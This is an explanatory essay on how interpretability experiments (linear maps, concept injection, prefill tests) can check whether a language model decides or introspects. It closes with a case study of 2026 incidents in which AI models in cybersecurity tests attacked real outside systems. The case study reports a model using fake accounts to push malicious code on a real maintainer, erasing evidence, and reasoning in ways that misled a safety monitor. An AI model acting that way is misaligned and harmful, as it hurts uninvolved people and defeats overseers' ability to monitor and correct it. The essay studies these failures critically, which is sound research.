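Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two. However, training had put each variable in its own set of neurons, which made the variables easy for a linear map to find. Other networks may store variables in forms that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that do this, though they know of no case in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

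Testing on new inputs also helps, but it matters what is new about them. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, so the map for that model had depended on particular names. On the trained version, the complex map still scored 100 per cent and a linear map did fairly well. New inputs aren't always enough, though, because non-linear maps fitted both algorithms in the three-pair task even though the test inputs were new.

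The third restriction, which limits what the mapping itself may compute, addresses the original worry most directly. The redescribed circuit passed because the mapping computed the final answer. We would like to forbid mappings that can do the task themselves, but there is no agreed way to measure this. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe may be and never settled it.

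An untrained network is a rough substitute, because any success there must come more from the map than from anything the network has learned. It is rough because training can also make a network harder to map. The two smallest Pythia models, for example, fitted the algorithm less well after training than before.

### Applying this to a claim about deciding

In the earlier example of the assistant with a weather tool, the claim is that the assistant compares the value of checking the forecast with the value of answering at once. The rival explanation is that questions about the weather simply trigger the tool. The first step is to find two runs that, when combined, would distinguish between these explanations, as in the example with numbers. The values here are invented, and only their order matters.

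| Run | Value of checking | Value of answering at once | Action if it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is slow | 3 | 1 | Check |
| The tool is fast, and the user has pasted in this morning's forecast | 8 | 5 | Check |
| First run, with the value of answering taken from the second | 3 | 5 | Answer at once |

The assistant uses the tool in both original runs, so the routine predicts that it will use it in the third as well.

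The researcher should choose the layer, the tokens and the kind of map, learn the map on one set of requests, and then freeze it before making the swaps that will be used as evidence. It is better still to take the directions from a separate source. For its swaps of "spider" for "ant", Anthropic's team used directions it had calculated from unrelated texts and did not adjust them to make the swaps succeed.

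Next, the researcher repeats the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. That copy won't write a usable tool call, so the score should depend only on which of the two actions it makes more probable. If the comparison fits the trained model 97 per cent of the time and the random one 95 per cent, the 97 per cent is hardly evidence that the trained model makes that comparison.

Researchers should run the same search for the routine, using the same kind of map, and count only the swaps where the two explanations predict different actions. If the explanations agree on 90 out of 100 swaps, a model that follows the routine perfectly will still match the comparison's predictions on those 90.

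Finally, the frozen map should work on requests unlike those used to find it. A map learned on weather questions could be tested on questions about train times or share prices, and with a tool that is expensive rather than slow. If the swaps work only for weather questions, the two directions probably represent something about those questions rather than the value of each option. The Sokoban account did well on this kind of test, since it needed no learned map and helped researchers extend the network to a much larger board.

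A model that passed all this would be comparing two values, but it might repeat the comparison at every step and never settle on a choice. To test for commitment, the researcher needs to add a third variable to the algorithm, one that holds the choice already made and that only a strong enough new reason can change. The researcher would copy that variable from a run where the assistant had decided to check the forecast into a run where it was still undecided, then mention that the tool is slow. If the variable is real, the assistant should now check the forecast more often than it would have without the copy.

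## What the model's own reports can add

We could ask the assistant about its choice instead of searching for a variable that holds it. Suppose it calls the weather tool, and when the user asks why, it replies, "I decided to check because forecasts change quickly." This reply alone is weak evidence that it made a decision. Training text is full of people explaining their decisions, so a model can write such a sentence whether or not it decided anything. The conversation also shows the tool call, so the model could infer a decision from it just as any other reader could. The reason it gives may be equally weak evidence, since Qwen3-4B wrote plausible reasons for tool calls that steering had produced.

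People do something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between faces, secretly switched the faces, and then asked them to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell only because they had a separate record of the original choice. In a later brain-computer interface study, people's reports reflected both internal evidence about their decision and external feedback. So a report can be partly right about a decision, and we need some way to tell which part is right.

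The number game also showed that a model can report an earlier choice it never made. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of trusting such a report "deferred commitment" and finds it in a study by Luo and colleagues, who asked a model for its secret at several points in a guessing game. They concluded from its changing answers that its belief had drifted, but the answers may have changed only because the conversation had grown longer.

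### Four criteria for a report

Jack Lindsey sets out four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | A model says it knows something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the report would have been different too | A model correctly says that it is a transformer, but only because training taught it to |
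| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model steered towards a topic notices, after a few sentences, that it keeps mentioning it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as a state of its own before or while it reports it | Researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

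In the last example, the model needn't have registered anything about its own state before it produced the word. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this fourth criterion directly, but looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that the model can't answer just by naming the active concept. Activity for "love" makes the model more likely to say "love", but there's no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

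### A word the model did not choose

In the experiment most relevant to deciding, the experimenter shows the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asks what word comes to mind, but fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models typically reply that it was an accident.

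Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model now tended to say that it had meant the word. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although in one case it then admitted that the reason was odd. Such an answer still counted as accepting the word.

He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

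- Injecting a different, random word at the same place shows whether any disturbance would make the model accept "bread".
- Injecting "bread" after the forced answer, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The concept had to be there before the answer.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence under the same injection shows whether it can still read the text.

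Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in how often they disowned the word. Many of the other seven Claude models showed a smaller drop. The comparison used whichever layer and injection strength worked best for each model, which tends to exaggerate small effects. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were the newest of the nine models, but they are now well behind the best models available.

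The visible text was identical with and without the injection, so the model must have based its changed answer partly on its earlier activations. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking its answer against a stored intention. This interpretation has some support because he took the vectors from moments when the model was about to talk about the word.

But the injection may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable response to it. A model can copy a sentence perfectly and still associate it with the wrong thing. The model would then have been judging whether the word fitted what it had read, not remembering what it had intended to say. Even a stored intention in Lindsey's sense might be only a leaning towards a word, because nothing in the experiment shows that the choice of word was ever open or that anything settled it.

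In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a trace the model had formed itself. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. The trained assistant tends to settle on one food before it writes anything, much more than the base model does. When the experimenters started its answer with "Haggis is", it usually recognized that someone else had written those words.

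They then replaced the vectors that the model had stored at the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. The model's probability of reporting interference fell below 1 per cent in four of the five subjects tested this way, and to 16 per cent in the fifth. In all eight subjects, the reverse edit at some point made the model disown answers it had written freely. Both edits could work even when made after the answer was complete.

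This shows that the model compares its answer with something stored at the question. But the edit came close to replacing "think of a food" with "describe haggis", and an answer about haggis fits the second request better, so the model may have compared its answer with what the user asked for. A cleaner test would take two wordings of the open request that lead the model to pick different foods and swap their stored vectors, since neither wording names a specific food.

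*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that writing style, stray formatting and whether a task had succeeded also affected whether a model disowned text. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that open models often claimed text they had not chosen, and that their answers depended on how the question was worded.

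### Noticing an injected concept

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model learns that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, and must say whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best layer and strength for the injection, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected the thought and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so they couldn't infer the injection from their own output. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

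Lindsey also measured whether models can control their activations. When he told a model to think about aquariums while copying a sentence, its activity for "aquariums" was stronger than when he told it not to think about them. Even when told not to, the model often showed more of this activity than normal. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. These results concern control more than self-report, and Lindsey says this control may not require introspection.

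Outside researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4 to 32 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about them later. Qwen-32B usually denied noticing anything, but the scores it computed for possible answers still reflected the injection.

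### Simpler explanations

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Godet found that steering Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injection. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 on 20 unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no such effect. Lederman and Mahowald found a more specific bias. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. At the layers where it distinguished the two, in up to 29 per cent of replies it still claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the result.

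Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by tracing how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. A set of "gate" features normally promotes the answer "no". An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The features that most promoted "yes" had no such effect, which counts against the explanation that injections simply push the model towards agreement.

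Even so, a model can detect a change in its state without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Correct names came later in its replies than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less at the later layers. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses its content. Macar and colleagues also find that detecting and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. So a model that reports a decision could be right that something in its state had changed but wrong to call it a decision.

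In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell these trials from the ones with a real injection.

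Singh and colleagues point out that a program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long. They conclude that passing this test can't establish introspection, but not that models lack it. Lindsey had suggested an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. Such a detector would still respond to the model's internal state, because the text doesn't change when a concept is injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also holds the text fixed while varying the location of the injection, and concludes that models process information about their state before they answer. But a detector that responds to anything unusual is of little use for identifying ordinary decisions.

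The newest objection is about how easy the information is to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had disturbed.

| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

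A probe scored 37.2 per cent even on the untrained network. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model could report the disturbance's location without any broader access to its own processing. However, the model may not use the same trace as the probe. It also had to learn to report the location, which a probe could decode long before, and it did much worse when the disturbance came at a later layer (37.7 per cent).

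Morris and Plunkett describe a more general problem, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention may produce a true report without acting through the state the report describes. They think the detection test is the least vulnerable to this, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. The forced-word test is more vulnerable because the injected concept is the word the model has to judge, so the injection could make the word seem familiar without creating anything like an intention to say it.

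### Weighing a report

The detection results show how differently a "yes" and a "no" should count. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model correctly reports 20 per cent of them. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent. After a correct report, the chance that there was an injection is therefore at least

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) = 87%

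Without one, it is still about

0.80 / (0.80 + 1.00) = 44%

so the model's failure to report anything barely changes the odds. Training can make denials even less informative. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Nobody has comparable rates for "I decided to", because there are few confirmed decisions to check such reports against, which is also a problem when testing features. A report should therefore count as one measurement, to be checked by intervening on the state it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does this for preferences acquired in training, testing in 32 pairs of fine-tuned models whether a model's description of its preference has the same internal cause as its behaviour. The models learned to act on a preference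 well before they could describe it faithfully.

A researcher testing the weather assistant's choice variable could also ask the assistant for a report. After copying in the settled choice, they would ask it in one run whether it had already settled, and in another run mention the slow tool as before. As a control, they would repeat both runs with an equally large edit to something unrelated. If only the real edit makes the assistant both say it had settled and stick to checking, the report is good evidence of a settled choice. If the assistant says it had settled but drops the plan as readily as before, the report reflects something other than commitment.

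## A worked case: the cyber-test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had acted against real outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Some Claude models went beyond that network and attacked companies or people unconnected to the tests. To judge this conduct, we need to know what the models took to be real, what they were trying to do, and whether they decided to go ahead despite the harm.

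Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library and used a login it obtained that way to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' systems after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after it tried and failed to abort a task that had become impossible.

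UK AISI found a fifth incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

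### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained the attacks as a mistake, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

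The transcript of the Mythos 5 incident contains many such statements. The model treated what it found as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time, and clearly labelled it as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1 per cent. After one of those three, it wrote that attacking the real service would not be okay, then concluded that the service was probably simulated. When Anthropic's researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems.

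That comparison is a little unfair, because the fresh copies hadn't read that the exercise had no internet access. Suppose a model starts with a 99 per cent probability that everything is simulated, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. One piece should barely lower that probability, but seven independent pieces would multiply the odds of a real system by 2^7, making them 128 to 99 in favour. The evidence wasn't independent, since a good enough replica would produce all of it, so it's hard to say when Mythos 5 should have concluded that the system was real. But it never systematically tested whether it was.

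The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. This share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and later almost to zero, although the model kept receiving evidence that the internet was real.

When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, acknowledgements rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with humans, but it may just speculate more when told the question is private. Researchers could check this by asking the same private question in an exercise where everything really is simulated, and seeing whether false acknowledgements rise as well.

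Anthropic also argues that when the model's answers contradicted each other, at least one can't have been an honest report of its beliefs. This goes beyond the evidence, because people often revise an honest estimate when someone challenges it. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. The revision is suspicious because it made continuing easier to justify, but both estimates could still have been honest.

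Readings of the model's internal states add little. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated during 234 actions. For 44 of them, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, indicated that something was real. But "real" here may only mean that a web page works. Running the same tool on a fully simulated exercise would show how often it produces the word even then. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

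Replays with one fact changed are more informative. When the researchers added stronger signs that the systems were real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it still acted outside the practice network in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. If the model attacked only because it believed the systems were simulated, these doubts should have made it attack less often. But it could have said that the systems might be real while still thinking that they probably weren't. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route.

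So Mythos 5 may have believed that it was in a simulation, or it may have had no settled view, because so little of what it did depended on having one. The replays are evidence against its having been certain all along that its targets were real, since it would then have learned nothing new from the outright statement.

### Whether the task shaped the belief

AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), goes further and suggests that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue. The report lists 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the situation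 was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested.

The AISI team calls this "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks, and says the motive was probably to complete the task but that this is hard to analyse. The caution is justified because a model trained on many simulated exercises might assume from habit that everything in an exercise is fake, and in these tests a motive to complete the task would favour the same conclusion.

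A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving Mythos 5 a task for which "simulated" is the inconvenient answer, such as telling the maintainers of real projects about a spelling mistake and skipping any simulated ones. If Mythos 5 now concludes that the same maintainer is real, its task is shaping its conclusions. If it still concludes that the maintainer is simulated, habit is the better explanation.

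We should expect the models in these transcripts to have reached conclusions that let them continue, even if models reach such conclusions no more often than inconvenient ones. A model that reached an inconvenient conclusion would usually have stopped early, leaving no incident to investigate. This selection effect weakens the apparent evidence for a motive in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model reached a different conclusion that also let it continue. When asked, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but 75 per cent of the time it also said that it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none.

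### What they were trying to do

The evidence that the models were trying to achieve something is much stronger. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the incident Anthropic studied, and when one route closed it looked for another. Persistence and changes of method are signs of trying, but they don't show which outcome the model was trying to achieve, although the replays give some indication.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
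|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | Stated outright that the system was real | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23% of replays, mostly by just reading |
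| Research model | Gave it a permitted way to end an impossible task | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

If the research model had wanted to attack outsiders as an end in itself, being allowed to give up shouldn't have stopped it. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to abort its task eight times. Anthropic reports finding no goals beyond the assigned task, a claim that doesn't go beyond the evidence.

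There is less evidence about Mythos 5, because the test with a permitted exit used only the research model. Mythos 5 may have been trying to finish the exercise or following a routine of attacking whatever it could reach. To distinguish between these, a researcher could give the model the hidden data halfway through a simulated attack. If it stops, the attack was a means to finishing the exercise, and if it continues, the routine is more likely.

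Even if finishing the exercise was the only goal, Mythos 5 probably also intended the maintainer to accept its code, by Ward and colleagues' definition, because it needed that to happen. Harm to the project's users may have been a side effect, since the attack would have served its purpose without harming them.

### Whether Mythos 5 decided to go ahead despite the harm

AISI wrote in its August report on the incident that Mythos 5 "decided to attempt" the exercise by attacking the project. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI also said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The two statements are compatible if "decided" means only that the model chose a method. The model decided to go ahead despite the harm only if it took the harm into account before settling whether to proceed.

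Järviniemi and colleagues came closest to testing this. During long tasks, an agent regularly replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, removed wording that described people as simulated, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue from each version, with another AI system simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

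With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the statements didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 statements, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. It continued in three of 25 runs even when the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack.

This striking result has two limits. The team counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. The rate was also already at its maximum, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 89 per cent.

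The AISI team describes an inconsistency between the model's behaviour and its answers. The experiment doesn't show that the model knew the attack was harmful and went ahead anyway. The model gave its answers in separate runs, where someone had asked, and the question may have prompted a judgement that it never made while attacking. The maze agent in the study by Okcu and colleagues behaved similarly when it correctly reported a wall that it had just chosen to walk into. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

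To test whether the model knew about the harm and ignored it or failed to consider it, a researcher could pause the task, ask whether the attacks would hurt a real person, and leave the model's answer in the transcript when the task resumes. Control runs would instead contain an equally long exchange about something else. If the attacks stop only in runs where the model has said that they would hurt a real person, it had probably failed to consider this before. If they continue after it has said so, the claim that it went ahead despite the harm becomes much stronger.

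The simulated responses also make the case harder to interpret. When the team asked the same question after every turn, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues say that the evidence available to the model didn't support this. But the responses really were simulated, and the model may have noticed signs of that. That can't be the whole explanation, because its answers shifted the same way in Anthropic's incident, where the systems were real.

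There is also little evidence of a settled choice. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the turn where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, the model did not proceed in about 23 per cent of the replays. So more than one outcome was possible, but a random draw could produce the same variation. In another test, they reminded the model which systems were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

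Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A commitment might explain it, but so might models' tendency to continue a text as it began. Since the researchers had inserted the reminder into an existing transcript, the model could read three turns in which it seemed to have already ignored the reminder. A better test of commitment would compare adding the AISI team's 16 statements before the model first considers the attack with adding them afterwards. If the statements prevent the attack only when they come early, the model had probably already committed to the attack by the later point.

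In their main comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5 and five of the six other models, including two from OpenAI. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When they asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. But the AISI team says it can't tell how much each contributed.

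### Whether Mythos 5 concealed anything

The model used fake accounts to mislead the maintainer, and in one of AISI's replays it reasoned about how to disguise its code. This is good evidence that it was trying to cause a false belief. But if it took the maintainer for a scripted character, its conduct was closer to bluffing in a game than to deceiving a real person. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. The word "Ignored" in his headline suggests that the model had registered the harm, which nobody has established.

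It would be more worrying if a model hid its actions from the people running the test. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents it studied. Callahan (2026) reports in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that Mythos 5 erased evidence when challenged in the AISI incident. The model may have been hiding what it had done, or clearing the way for another attempt. Researchers could test this by replaying the incident in a simulation that leaves the evidence in place but makes another attempt impossible. If the model still erased the evidence, hiding would be the better explanation.

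The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When the monitor could read the reasoning in Mythos 5's transcript, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the claims about a simulation persuaded it that nobody was at risk. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. This doesn't show that the reasoning was meant to mislead the monitor, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. Researchers could test this by telling the model in some replays that a monitor reads its reasoning, and in others that nobody does. If it claims to be in a simulation mainly when told about the monitor, those claims are probably meant for the monitor.
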